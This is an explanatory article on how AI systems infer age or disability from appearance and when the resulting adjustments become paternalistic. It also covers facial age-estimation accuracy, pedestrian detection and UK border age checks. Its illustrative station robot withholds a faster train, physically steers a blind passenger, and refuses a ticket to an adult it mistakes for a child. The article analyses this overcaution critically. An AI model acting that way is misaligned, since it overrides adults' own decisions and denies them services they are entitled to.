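# Judging Vulnerability by Appearance and the Risk of Paternalistic AI Help

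## What it means to judge someone vulnerable by appearance

Judging vulnerability by appearance means taking something perceived about a person, such as a face, gait, voice or wheelchair, as a sign that the person is old, disabled or a child, and then treating that person as at higher risk of harm. People do this constantly. Age is among the first things they notice about one another, according to the World Health Organization's *Ageism*. Machines now do it too. A camera can estimate an age, a chatbot can infer a disability from a message, and a robot can act on either. The judgment can bring a person help she wants, but it can also take a decision away from her. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices without consent, for that person's own good.

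An imaginary service robot in a railway station answers questions, sells tickets and can accompany passengers to the platform. The example is not far-fetched, since *Choreographing Trash Cans* (2025) mentions autonomous cleaning machines in transport hubs and trash-collecting robots in stations. When the robot meets a woman with a white cane, it takes her by the elbow and steers her toward the elevator. It shows a stooped man of eighty the timetable in large type, talks to him slowly, and leaves out the fastest connection because it allows only four minutes to change trains. When a thirty-five-year-old commuter with dwarfism asks for a ticket to work, the robot classifies her as a child, refuses to sell her a ticket unless an adult is present, and alerts station staff to an unaccompanied minor.

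### Four steps from cue to adjustment

All of these encounters follow the same steps. The robot's sensors register an *appearance cue* (the cane, the stoop, the commuter's height), and its software assigns a *category* (blind, old, child). The category comes with an *assumed need*, such as guidance or a guardian. That need triggers an *adjustment*, a change in what the system says, shows, allows or does because of whom it takes the person to be.

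*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, uses three layers instead: input (what the robot observes), modelling (what it infers) and output (what it changes). It helps to split the modelling layer in two, because a category can be right while the need attached to it is wrong. A white cane is a very good sign that its owner has impaired sight but a poor sign that she wants to be guided to the elevator, since she may cross this station twice a day and know it well. In the commuter's case, the category itself is wrong, so the inferred need and any help that follows are based on a mistake.

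Brief encounters make both inferences worse. A robot that lives with someone for months can build a model of that person, but Andriella and colleagues argue that in a short encounter a robot can do little more than adapt to the context and to what is true of a group. They add that systems with little data tend toward stereotypes, and that bodily signals such as gaze and hesitation are highly ambiguous. A passenger standing motionless in front of a ticket machine may be confused or comparing fares.

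How people read a cue also depends on what else they can see. An adult three feet nine inches tall, writing for The Mighty, describes being handed a children's menu at a restaurant and then, a few hours later, buying cigarettes without being asked for ID. Such mistakes became more common during the pandemic, when masks hid the writer's face. Even noticing a cue, before inferring anything from it, may have moral weight. Stohr (2018) argues in *Pretending Not to Notice* that conventions about what people notice in others, and what they choose not to notice, have significant moral implications. Designers would have to build such conventions into a sensor.

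### Which adjustments are paternalistic

The word *paternalism* comes from the Latin for father and means, as Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, explains, treating another person like a child. For the commuter that is close to a literal description. Sorting the other cases takes a sharper definition, and Gerald Dworkin supplies a widely used one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing, or omitting, Z when:

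1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does this without Y's consent;
3. X's only reason is the belief that Z will improve Y's welfare or in some way promote Y's good.

Dworkin counts an act as done without consent even when the person affected doesn't know what is happening, and so has neither agreed nor refused. This applies to the man of eighty, who never finds out that there was a faster train.

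The condition about motive is hard to apply to a robot, which has no beliefs about anyone's welfare in any obvious sense. It has to apply instead to the people who wrote the robot's rules, and their reasons may be mixed. Suppose the railway blocks sales to apparent children only because a regulator would otherwise fine it. On Dworkin's definition that isn't paternalism, even though the commuter still misses her train. Dworkin asks whether requiring a single motive is too strong.

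Whether an adjustment by the robot is paternalistic depends mostly on whether it counts as interference. Dworkin's clear cases of interference are threatening bodily compulsion, lying, withholding information that a person has a right to have, and imposing requirements or conditions. The table lists the robot's possible adjustments roughly from mild to severe and assesses whether each is interference, assuming that nobody consented and that the motive was the passenger's good.

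| Adjustment | At the station | Interference? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Timetable in larger text | No |
| Speech | Slower delivery, simpler words | No, if no information drops out |
| Content | Fastest connection left out | Yes, if the passenger has a right to know of it |
| Access | No ticket without an adult present | Yes |
| Physical action | Steering a passenger by the elbow | Yes |
| Telling a third party | Message to staff about a lone child | Disputed |

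Larger text and slower speech are not paternalistic. They may be unnecessary or irritating, but the man can still read every line and take any train. The categories in the table are less distinct than they look, though. Larger type leaves room for fewer trains on the screen, and if the software decides which ones to drop, it changes the content as well as the format. Physical action also doesn't always interfere with a person. A robot can roll a stray suitcase out of the woman's path without doing anything to her.

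Suppose the robot lists every route to the platform but puts the elevator above the stairs. This is a nudge, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's term for arranging choices to steer people toward what is good for them without forbidding any option or significantly changing what the options cost. They call their view "libertarian paternalism". It is doubtful that a nudge meets Dworkin's interference condition, since the stairs are still on the list.

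The message to staff is hard to judge for a different reason: it stops nobody from doing anything. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a wife hides her sleeping pills so that her possibly suicidal husband cannot take them. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is unclear whether she limits his liberty, and Dworkin leaves the case open. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper on paternalism, uses a broader condition that covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty. Under that condition the message looks worse, because whether to involve the staff was the commuter's decision. If a guard then comes over and detains her, that is interference under either condition.

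All of these judgments change if the person consents. Andriella and colleagues use the word *customisation* only for changes the user specifies. If a passenger sets the robot to "short answers only", the robot isn't withholding information from him in any objectionable sense.

Dworkin reports John Stuart Mill's view that people who would interfere with an adult of sound mind bear the burden of proof, whereas with a child the burden falls on those who resist paternalism. On this view, mistaking an adult for a child reverses the burden, so the commuter has to prove that she may buy a ticket. This does not settle whether paternalism is wrong in a given case. "Soft" paternalists, for instance, would allow interference to find out whether a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily.

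### Kinds of vulnerability, and the trouble with labels

An interference can be paternalistic whether or not the person was in danger, so vulnerability needs its own definition. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) starts from the common definition, a raised risk of harm or a reduced capacity to protect oneself, and distinguishes three overlapping kinds of vulnerability.

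*Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and depending on other people. Everyone has it, to a degree that varies with age, health, disability and other factors. If the eighty-year-old man falls on the platform, he may break a hip where a student would get a bruise. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances or gets worse because of them. The woman with the cane runs no special risk of missing her train unless the station announces a platform change only on a screen.

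*Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships and institutions, and also from protective measures that backfire. The main example in Rogers and colleagues is the Australian government's 2007 emergency intervention in the Northern Territory, which was ostensibly meant to protect Aboriginal children but, in their view, created new vulnerability. On a smaller scale, wrongly judging someone to be vulnerable can also create some vulnerability. In SurvivorNet's *Shauna Rae Bravely Raises Awareness*, Rae, a television personality with pituitary dwarfism who is three feet ten inches tall, says that being mistaken for a child makes her "feel very vulnerable" and can even make a situation unsafe.

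Modest survey evidence supports that pattern. For *No laughing matter*, Shakespeare, Thompson and Wright (2010) collected questionnaires from 81 adults with restricted growth in the north of England and interviewed 50 of them. Strangers had stared or pointed at 96% and had physically touched 33%, and 63% had often felt unsafe when out. These percentages are rough because the sample was not random (45 of the 81 belonged to the association that initiated the project). Much of the harm respondents described came from other people's reactions. Some who had started using a wheelchair found it a relief, because people are used to wheelchairs and tended to ignore them.

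Rogers and colleagues also distinguish *dispositional* vulnerability, an ongoing susceptibility to some harm, from *occurrent* vulnerability, a need that is present now. Appearance can at best reveal the dispositional kind. Whether the woman with the cane needs anything this morning depends on the loudspeakers, the crowd and how well she knows the building, none of which her appearance shows.

Research ethics has tried sorting people into vulnerable groups and has largely backed away from it. The Belmont Report, an American document of the late 1970s on experiments with human subjects, picked out racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions. Critics found such labels too narrow because they reduced vulnerability to trouble with giving informed consent, which left out dangerous protocols and researchers with conflicts of interest. Critics of later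 practice objected that the category had grown to include nearly everyone and made whole groups look incapable of managing their own affairs. Protecting these groups often meant excluding them from research. Doctors who helped revise the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, blamed exclusion by default for "enormous gaps in medical knowledge" about certain populations, according to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*. *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) reports that the 2000 version named five vulnerable groups, the 2013 version gave no examples, and the 2024 version refers to people in "a situation of more vulnerability".

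A robot that sorts passengers by age and disability returns to the approach that the Declaration abandoned. Engineers use these labels because the robot has only half a minute with each person, a limit that an ethics committee doesn't face, but the short time doesn't make the labels any better.

### Where the disadvantage lies

The argument over labels follows an older one about disability. The medical model explains the disadvantages of disabled people by pathological states of their bodies and minds. The social model explains them by a society that excludes people with impairments or builds as though they did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* quotes the classic British statement, from the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation in 1976: "it is society which disables physically impaired people." Pritchard (2015), writing on dwarfism and public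 space, takes up the idea that designers gear spaces toward people of average stature. On that view, the station's ticket counter disadvantages the commuter because it was built too high. Critics reply that strong versions of the social model understate what impairment does by itself. The survey by Shakespeare and colleagues is relevant here too, since 84% of respondents reported regular pain, which a lower counter would not relieve. The choice of model tends to affect where one looks for a remedy. The medical model favors identifying the impaired passenger and adjusting to her. The social model favors spoken announcements and a lower counter for everybody, which require no guess about anyone. But according to the encyclopedia entry, knowing what causes a disadvantage does not by itself determine who should change.

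*Ageism* and *ableism* can enter at any of the four steps. WHO defines ageism as stereotypes (how people think), prejudice (how they feel) and discrimination (how they act) based on age, and it can affect a teenager as well as an 80-year-old. Ableism is prejudice or unfair treatment based on disability, including well-meant treatment that assumes incompetence. *Ableist paternalism* is paternalism based only on the fact that someone is, or seems, disabled.

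### Error and disrespect

The robot can go wrong by being mistaken, and it can go wrong while being perfectly correct.

A system can *wrongly flag* a person as vulnerable or as a child, or it can *miss* that she is. It can make both errors about the same passenger. The robot flags the commuter as a child because of her height, and if she is like most of the adults in the survey, her back pain has no visible signs for it to detect. One respondent, aged 25, complained that people who saw her walking about assumed there was nothing wrong with her. Errors can also reinforce themselves. Andriella and colleagues describe a loop in which a robot keeps simplifying tasks for someone, the person adapts, and the robot's data then appear to confirm that she needed simple tasks.

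Treating someone disrespectfully does not require a false belief about them. Suppose the man of eighty really is hard of hearing and would have missed the four-minute connection. The robot's guesses are all true, but it may still address him in the voice that adults use for toddlers. *Offensive Beneficence* (Cureton, 2016) starts from similar cases among human beings, in which a sincere act of kindness benefits someone but the recipient also finds it deeply insulting. *Treating Disabled Adults as Children*, also by Cureton, states the difficulty in Kantian terms. It seems possible to respect a disabled woman's basic rights and recognize her intrinsic worth, yet still press unwanted help on her or talk down to her. Cureton's explanation of what is wrong with this is that Kant's duties of respect include specific forms of respectful treatment beyond what every rational being is owed. A woman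 of 72 in the survey by Shakespeare and colleagues put the complaint more simply, saying "you pat children and dogs on the head".

Andriella and colleagues make much the same distinction for robots, between biased user models, which misrepresent the person, and dehumanization, in which the system treats a person as a profile to optimize. They argue that dehumanization can occur even when the profile is accurate, but concede that the case for this is so far more conceptual than empirical.

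The distinction matters to engineers because a better classifier would fix only one of these problems. It would have let the commuter buy her ticket, but it wouldn't have helped the woman with the cane, whom the robot classified correctly and then took by the elbow.

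## How accurately software reads age and disability from appearance

The station robot mistook a thirty-five-year-old commuter for a child. There are good data on how often real software misjudges age from faces. A US government laboratory has run dozens of age estimators on about eleven million photographs. There are few data on disability. Engineers have built detectors for wheelchairs and walkers, but the large tests of age software contain no separate results for disabled people.

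### From a photograph to a number

Facial age estimation estimates a person's age from an image without trying to identify them. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) divides the process into four stages. A detector finds the face in the picture. A liveness check rules out printed photographs and replayed videos. A neural network estimates an age from the pixels, and a rule turns that age into a decision, usually by comparing it with a threshold.

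In *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) describe SwinAge, software they built to estimate age from photographs for Aadhaar, India's national identity program. SwinAge locates the centers of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, shifts and rescales the picture until those five points sit in standard positions on a grid of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network that earlier researchers had trained on face recognition converts the grid into a set of features, and a smaller network converts those features into an estimated age. Athar's team trained the smaller network on 1.45 million enrollment photographs, each with a declared date of birth, by repeatedly adjusting it to bring its estimates closer to the declared ages.

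The usual score for such a system is the *mean absolute error*. For each photograph, subtract the actual age from the estimated age and drop the minus sign if there is one, then average the results:

MAE = (|estimate₁ − age₁| + … + |estimateₙ − ageₙ|) / n

If the software overestimates one person's age by four years and underestimates another's by two, its mean absolute error is three years. Ignoring the direction of the errors keeps them from canceling out, but it also hides whether the software tends to guess too old or too young, which matters a great deal.

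SwinAge has a mean absolute error of 2.94 years, or 3.77 without the step that aligns the face. General-purpose models that accept images can also estimate age, but less accurately; three of them had average errors of 4.16 to 5.14 years on the same photographs. All of these figures measure agreement with official records. Some of those records are false, which is why the program wanted an age estimator.

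### What a threshold does to small errors

Whether a three-year error in estimating a person's age is harmless depends on how close they are to the threshold.

Suppose an age estimator is right on average at every age, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 years. Its mean absolute error is then 3 × √(2/π), or about 2.4 years, which would be a good result. A website for adults uses it to admit anyone whose estimated age is at least 18. A girl on her seventeenth birthday gets in if the software overestimates her age by at least a year, which happens 37% of the time. A man on his twentieth birthday is turned away if it underestimates his age by more than two years, which happens 25% of the time.

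Operators know this, so they set the threshold above the legal age. According to Rijo, 25 has become standard where the legal limit is 18. To pass, the girl would now need to have her age overestimated by eight years, and the man by five.

| Threshold | 17-year-olds who pass (missed) | 20-year-olds blocked (wrongly flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% |

The software is equally accurate in both rows. Raising the threshold almost eliminates one kind of error but wrongly blocks nearly all young adults. "Blocked" usually means a second check, such as a document scan or a credit card, which takes a man carrying a passport a minute. If he has no document to show, or the machine offers no second check, he is stuck like the commuter. The same tradeoff applies to leaked age tests at the UK Home Office and to ChatGPT's age prediction, which the next section covers.

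### What NIST has measured

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the main public test of age-estimation software. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps on its own servers. According to NIST, the most accurate entrant in 2014 had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on a set of visa photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports a best result of 3.1 years on the same photographs.

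NIST's tables can mislead readers because they treat passing the age check as the positive outcome. A "false positive" is a minor whom the software takes for an adult, so in terms of vulnerability it is a missed case. The false alarm, an adult wrongly flagged as too young, is called a "false negative."

The agency last updated its results on July 29, 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and demographic gaps were shrinking among the newest algorithms in the May 2026 round. The lowest false positive rate at a threshold of 25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. The article doesn't give the ages behind that rate, which varies greatly with age. The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues breaks the results down by year of age for 33 algorithms. Each figure in the table is the share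 of people of a given age whom the software judged to be 25 or older, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The table shows the algorithms that made this error with the fewest and the most 17-year-olds, and the one in the middle of the ranking.

| Developer | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (fewest missed) | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Ondato (median) | 1.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 24.8% |
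| Hangzhuo AIlu (most missed) | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 71.7% |

Facial age estimation software varies widely in accuracy. Some products let through half of all 17-year-olds even with a seven-year buffer, so a buyer's choice of software matters. For people aged 18 to 24, mean absolute errors range from 1.9 years for one algorithm on police mugshots to 10.5 years for another on visa photographs.

The invented example also somewhat understated the miss rate. Regula's algorithm makes errors of about the size assumed there, and if those errors followed a bell curve, it would miss 0.4% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25. In NIST's data it misses 2.4%. Real errors probably include more large overestimates of young faces than a bell curve would predict, and Hanaoka (2025) warns in *FATE* that the distributions can be asymmetric.

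Sex and region of birth change the results considerably. NIST has no data on ethnicity for these photographs, so it uses country of birth as a proxy. For people aged 14 to 30, the smallest mean absolute error that Hanaoka highlights is 1.8 years, for men born in Eastern Europe, and the largest is 3.3 years, for women born in East Africa. The gaps can be far wider when the software judges whether someone is above an age threshold. One algorithm from the company Neurotechnology judged 6% of 17-year-old boys born in Eastern Europe to be 25 or older, and 84% of those born in West Africa. The company's next version lowered the West African figure to 10%, so the gap was not inherent in the faces. But the figure for boys born in East Asia barely changed, going from 36% to 37%. Most algorithms make this mistake more often with girls than with boys, though a few do the opposite.

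Raising the threshold further reduces the number of missed minors but sends more adults to a second check. Hanaoka and colleagues weight minors by how likely they are to try to get past a check, and count adults of every age from 18 to 71 equally. With one of Idemia's algorithms, moving the threshold from 22 to 31 reduces the share of minors missed from 2.4% to almost nothing and increases the share of adults sent to a second check from 7% to 25%. A perfect estimator would still send 24% of adults, because 13 of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are below 31. Nearly all of these second checks therefore result from the threshold itself, and more accurate software would reduce them much only if the operator also lowered the threshold.

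The test photographs are mostly easier to assess than what a robot would see. Immigration officers took many of them against a plain background, with eyeglasses off. Algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office photographs of the same people, and a moving passenger under station lighting is closer to the webcam case. NIST (2026) also uses self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself almost daily since 2000. Rijo reports that in the first round of tests, all six systems overestimated his age by about five years, and even the most consistent system's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. Averaging several pictures would smooth out the daily variation but would not correct the five-year overestimate.

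The overall ranking is of limited use to a railway choosing an age estimator. Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the order changes with the threshold, the image resolution, the demographics and the weight given to each age.

### Why old people look younger to the software

Age estimators tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's, an effect known as *regression to the mean*.

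Age-estimation software tends to guess too close to the average because of how it learns. Suppose a certain kind of lined face could belong to anyone between 65 and 80. If training penalizes squared errors, the best guess for that face is the average age of the people in the training data who look like that. This guess is too low for people near the top of the range and too high for people near the bottom. The variance of true ages equals the variance of the best guesses plus the average variance of age among people who look alike, so unless looks determine age completely, the best guesses must be less spread out than the true ages.

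Athar and colleagues found this pattern in every collection of photographs they examined, with estimates shifting from too old to too young somewhere between ages 30 and 40. On UTKFace, a public set of everyday photographs, SwinAge underestimated people over 70 by an average of 5.0 years. On AgeDB, a set of celebrity photographs, it overestimated the young by an average of 3.3 years and underestimated the old by 4.8, yet its average error over the whole set was almost exactly zero. The effect was weaker on the national-ID photographs, where SwinAge overestimated people under 20 by 0.3 years and underestimated people of 60 and over by 2.2. Those photographs are more uniform, and the set stops at age 75, which limits how high the estimates are likely to be.

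Even the weaker effect matters for Indian pensions, which have a minimum age of 60. Aadhaar's administrators want to catch people who falsely claim to have reached it. If the software compares its age estimate with 60, it wrongly places 21.4% of people over 60 below the limit, but only 2.6% of younger people above it. Ignoring every estimate within six years of the limit reduces the first figure to 3.6%. The consequences for a resident are mild by design, since a flag leads to a manual check while enrollment continues, but the people checked needlessly are mostly pensioners telling the truth.

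In a station, this bias would make a robot miss older passengers. Suppose the robot offers a seat to anyone it judges to be at least 70, and a woman of 72 comes in. With the same bell curve as before, it would offer her the seat 75% of the time if it had no bias, but 16% of the time if it underestimated ages by an average of five years.

### Equal averages and unequal mistakes

Under one common test of fairness, *equal error rates*, the software should miss the same share of minors and wrongly flag the same share of adults in every group. (Biometrics engineers use "equal error rate" differently, to mean the setting at which a system's two kinds of error are equally frequent.) A weaker test, *equal opportunity*, requires only one of the two shares to be the same across groups.

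Equal mean absolute errors across groups don't guarantee equal rates of missed minors or wrongly flagged adults. For example, an estimator might judge everyone in one group to be three years older than they are and everyone in a second group to be three years younger. The mean absolute error is three years in both groups, so a report that gave only that number would show no difference between them. But with a threshold of 18, all the missed minors would be in the first group, where 17-year-olds pass as 20, and all the wrongly flagged adults would be in the second, where 20-year-olds are blocked as 17.

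An age estimator with a low average error can still fail some groups far more often than others. In April 2025, an algorithm from Innovatrics had the lowest overall mean absolute error in NIST's test. With the threshold set at 25, it wrongly passed about 1% of 17-year-old girls born in Eastern Europe and about 20% of those born in East Africa. Athar and colleagues report that the mean absolute error of their model, SwinAge, is 0.3 years larger for women than for men, but they argue that this difference is a poor measure of harm. Auditors should instead compare how often each group is rejected or sent for a manual check, since those are the outcomes people experience.

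An audit needs the error rates themselves alongside any measure of how they differ between groups. NIST summarizes the differences between regions with a Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality, in which lower means more equal. For 17-year-old boys, Regula's algorithm has a poor coefficient of 0.66, because it misses none of those born in Eastern Europe and 3% of those born in West Africa. Hangzhuo AIlu's has an excellent coefficient of 0.15 but misses 34% to 68% of the boys, depending on the region, so its lower coefficient is not a sensible reason to choose it.

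A test also needs enough people from each group. The national-ID test set included 42 photographs of 26 transgender people, which Athar and colleagues considered too few to report on. The results do not include disabled people as a group.

### Faces unlike the ones in the training data

Neither the NIST evaluation nor the Aadhaar study shows how well age estimation works for people with Down syndrome, people with facial differences from a burn or a birth condition, or adults with restricted growth. NIST breaks its results down by age, sex, region of birth, image quality and eyeglasses, and the Aadhaar study by age and gender. The tests therefore don't show how large the errors are for these groups, or whether the software guesses too old or too young. It would be wrong to apply the general figures to these groups or to assert that the software must fail for them.

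The way these systems work still gives reasons to expect problems, starting with the first stage, which is finding a face. Most of the programs NIST tested fail on fewer than one picture in a thousand, but one could not process 4.3% of border photographs. If a detector trained on typical faces misses an unusual one, that person gets no estimate, and a mean absolute error computed from the remaining photographs would not reflect the failure.

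A second reason is the training formula. Because some dates of birth in the records are wrong, SwinAge's training gradually shifts toward a penalty that discounts very large errors. The penalty is 1 − exp(−e²/2σ²), where e is the error in years and σ is 3. Its slope determines how much a photograph changes the network, and the slope at an error of ten years is about one forty-seventh of the slope at three years. Discounting large errors is sensible when a clerk has mistyped the date of birth, but the formula also discounts a correctly labeled photograph of a thirty-five-year-old woman whom the software estimates to be twenty-five. Late in training, photographs like hers therefore do almost nothing to correct the software's estimates. This is an inference from the formula, and its practical importance has not been measured.

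On APPA-REAL, a public collection of photographs that records both people's real ages and how old they look to human observers, SwinAge came closer to apparent age than to real age, with mean absolute errors of 4.22 and 4.75 years respectively. If that holds generally, an adult whom strangers often take for a teenager should expect software to make much the same mistake. Errors can be much larger in very unusual cases. One of the worst in the study was on a photograph of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss at 95, whose age SwinAge estimated as 45.

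The commuter's height would not directly affect SwinAge's estimate, because the software first rescales every face to the same size, although some forms of restricted growth also affect the face. Athar and colleagues mention another system, MiVOLO, which estimates age from the face and the whole body together. A robot using that kind of software seems more likely to repeat the mistake in the station, though there are no measurements of this either.

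An earlier photograph might help when software consistently misjudges a person's age. NIST has tested a function that uses such a photograph along with the person's age when it was taken. With it, the mean absolute error of one Idemia algorithm fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years, according to Hanaoka. But the commuter would have to give the railway a dated photograph of herself, and the main attraction of estimating ages from faces was that nobody had to prove who they were.

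### Detecting equipment

Software meant to detect disability in public places mostly detects equipment. *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues, 2017) sorts people into five categories: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with someone pushing, people with crutches and people with walkers. The stated purpose is to let a robot recognize who needs more cautious interaction and provide assistance or guidance. This infers need directly from the category, which is more defensible in a hospital than in a station.

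Software has trouble telling mobility aids apart. *DROW* (2016) reports that a detector using laser distance measurements recognized wheelchairs well but often confused walkers with wheelchairs, perhaps because the training data contained many more wheelchairs. Mobility aids also vary a lot in appearance, so a camera-based detector needs many examples. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an existing collection of more than 17,000 images, all from indoor settings such as hospitals, and a smaller one of 5,819. The method used with the smaller collection detects people and aids separately and pairs them by distance. The robot could therefore record somebody else's walker as belonging to a passenger standing beside it.

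Even software that recognized every piece of equipment would be poor at identifying disability, because it would miss people like the woman in the restricted-growth survey whose pain nobody could see when she walked.

### People the camera doesn't notice

Before software can judge a person's age or disability, it has to detect the person, and it may fail to do so. For a self-driving car, this failure matters much more than getting someone's age wrong, and researchers have measured it fairly well for children.

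Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on street photographs from four datasets. The *miss rate* is the share of people for whom the software's box did not sufficiently overlap the box that human annotators drew. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. They therefore missed children almost twice as often, although people sometimes misquote the 20.14-percentage-point gap as "20% more". Li and colleagues measure fairness by the difference in miss rates, which is the equal-opportunity test from above. The average differences by gender (1.19 points) and skin tone (0.44 points) were small and not statistically significant, but at night the detectors missed noticeably more women than men.

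Better detectors did not close the gap for children. Faster RCNN, which had the lowest miss rate for children, missed 26% of them and 5% of adults. Size probably explains part of the gap, because children take up fewer pixels. But the photographs contained only 591 labeled children, compared with 19,524 adults, and annotators judged age by physical appearance, so they could have labeled an adult with restricted growth as a child. These were also research detectors working on single pictures, while a car gets many pictures of the same pedestrian, and the miss rates don't measure how often cars would hit people.

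Size does not fully explain which pedestrians detectors miss. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, some of them newer, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and compared miss rates by posture. At a fairly permissive confidence setting, the detectors missed people with straight legs close together more often than people in mid-stride, by 6.8 percentage points. They missed people in side view 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and someone crossing the road in front of a car usually appears in side view. When something hid a joint in the lower body, the miss rate rose by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The pattern persisted among people who appeared large in the picture. In contrast to the finding about children, the detector with the fewest misses overall also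 had the smallest gaps.

Neither team tested wheelchair users, and the posture findings give conflicting hints about how often detectors would miss them. A chair or an armrest may partly hide the user's legs, which suggests more misses. But a seated person's knees are bent, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues grouped anyone with a bent knee with people in mid-stride, whom the detectors missed less often. Only photographs of actual wheelchair users can settle the question, and few datasets label them. *PMMA* (2026) begins to fill that gap with a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal that covers nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids, and it reports tests of seven detectors and three systems that track people from frame to frame.

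## Age guesses in use at the UK border and in ChatGPT

A wrong guess about someone's age causes harm only when somebody acts on it. The Home Office, the UK's immigration ministry, acts on such guesses when young people arrive without papers and say they are children. OpenAI acts on them when its software concludes that a ChatGPT account probably belongs to a teenager. Both have a policy of treating doubtful cases as children, but different errors cause the most trouble. At the border, it is treating a child as an adult, because the child can end up in detention among adults. In ChatGPT, the reported complaints come from adults whom the software wrongly flagged as teenagers and who lose access to some content until they prove their age.

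### How officers judge age now

When someone without documents claims to be under 18 and immigration officers doubt it, they make an *initial age decision* based on the person's appearance and demeanor. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), they may treat the person as an adult without further inquiry only if two officers independently find that appearance and demeanor "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". If they have doubts but the case doesn't meet that standard, they treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority.

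Social workers there have much more information. They can ask about schooling and social history and see how the person looks after himself. The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) says that a full assessment takes them six to eight weeks on average, while officers at the border work quickly and often with incomplete information.

A 2025 inspection of the border system found that frontline officers were largely left to decide what "significantly" meant, often while under pressure to process arrivals quickly, Local Government Lawyer reported. The inspector also criticized a "lack of curiosity" about decisions that others later overturned. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (2025) made eight recommendations, and the Home Office accepted them all.

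Officers don't often declare themselves in doubt about a person's age. They made 4,320 initial decisions between July 2025 and March 2026, and used the provisional outcome, "treat as a child", in only 767, or 18% of those they had completed. They judged the person to be significantly over 18 in 1,905 cases and accepted that the person was a child in 1,363. In another 274 cases the person admitted to being an adult, and 11 were still open.

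### What the 17% measures

Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation* reported that 17% of the migrants officials judged to be adults from July to December 2025 turned out to be children. The percentage matches the official statistics but is easy to misread.

In those six months, 1,885 people were judged to be adults at their first age assessment. By April 2026, 949 of them had a second assessment on record. Of these, 326 had been found to be children and 377 were still waiting for a result. The 17% is 326 divided by 1,885. Of the 572 people whose second assessment had finished, 57% were found to be children.

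Neither figure is the officers' error rate. The 17% counts everyone who was still waiting for a second assessment, or who never had one, as a correctly identified adult. The 57% is probably too high, because people whom officers misjudged have more reason to seek another assessment. If the pending cases divide the way the finished ones did, the share of the 1,885 found to be children will rise to about 29%. The 17% is therefore better read as a minimum if the second assessments are right, but those are also judgments made without documents.

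The 1,885 people had a first assessment, which is usually made by border officers but sometimes by a local authority, so immigration officials didn't necessarily make all of these mistakes. A later Biometric Update article reported the finding backwards, describing the 17% as people wrongly identified as children.

Smaller samples also contain many children mistaken for adults. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites the inspector's review of 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. Officials recorded 304 age disputes over nine months under a scheme for returning people to France, which is supposed to exclude children. ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organizations, reported that the person was a minor in 94 of these disputes. These samples have the same selection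 problem as the 57%, because they include only people whose age somebody had disputed or reexamined.

### The planned software

The Home Office wants to give officers a camera-based age estimate as a second opinion. It announced the plan in July 2025 and signed a £322,000 contract with the German company Cognitec in May 2026. It is testing the technology this year and aims to use it at the border in 2027. Jha described the same timetable in November 2026.

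An officer who doubts a claimed age would photograph the person and compare the software's estimate with her own judgment. She wouldn't use the software if she were satisfied that the person was a child. The Home Office says the software can allow a margin of error like the one officers already apply, but it hasn't named a cutoff.

Most of the people whose ages an age-estimation system would need to judge correctly are close to 18. In the year to June 2026, 4,275 unaccompanied children claimed asylum, and 83% of them were 16 or 17, according to the Home Office's *How many people claim asylum in the UK?* (2026). The department's own guide says that even the best systems have an error of around 2.5 years in this age range.

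The department's internal tests found larger errors for some groups. *Asylum by Algorithm*, a June 2026 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports with WIRED and The Independent, drew on a leaked Home Office report from April 2025. Officials had run seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. The leaked report focuses on the best-performing supplier, which may or may not be Cognitec. On average, that supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18, and it was less accurate for female faces. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and its average error for girls from the region was 4.6 years.

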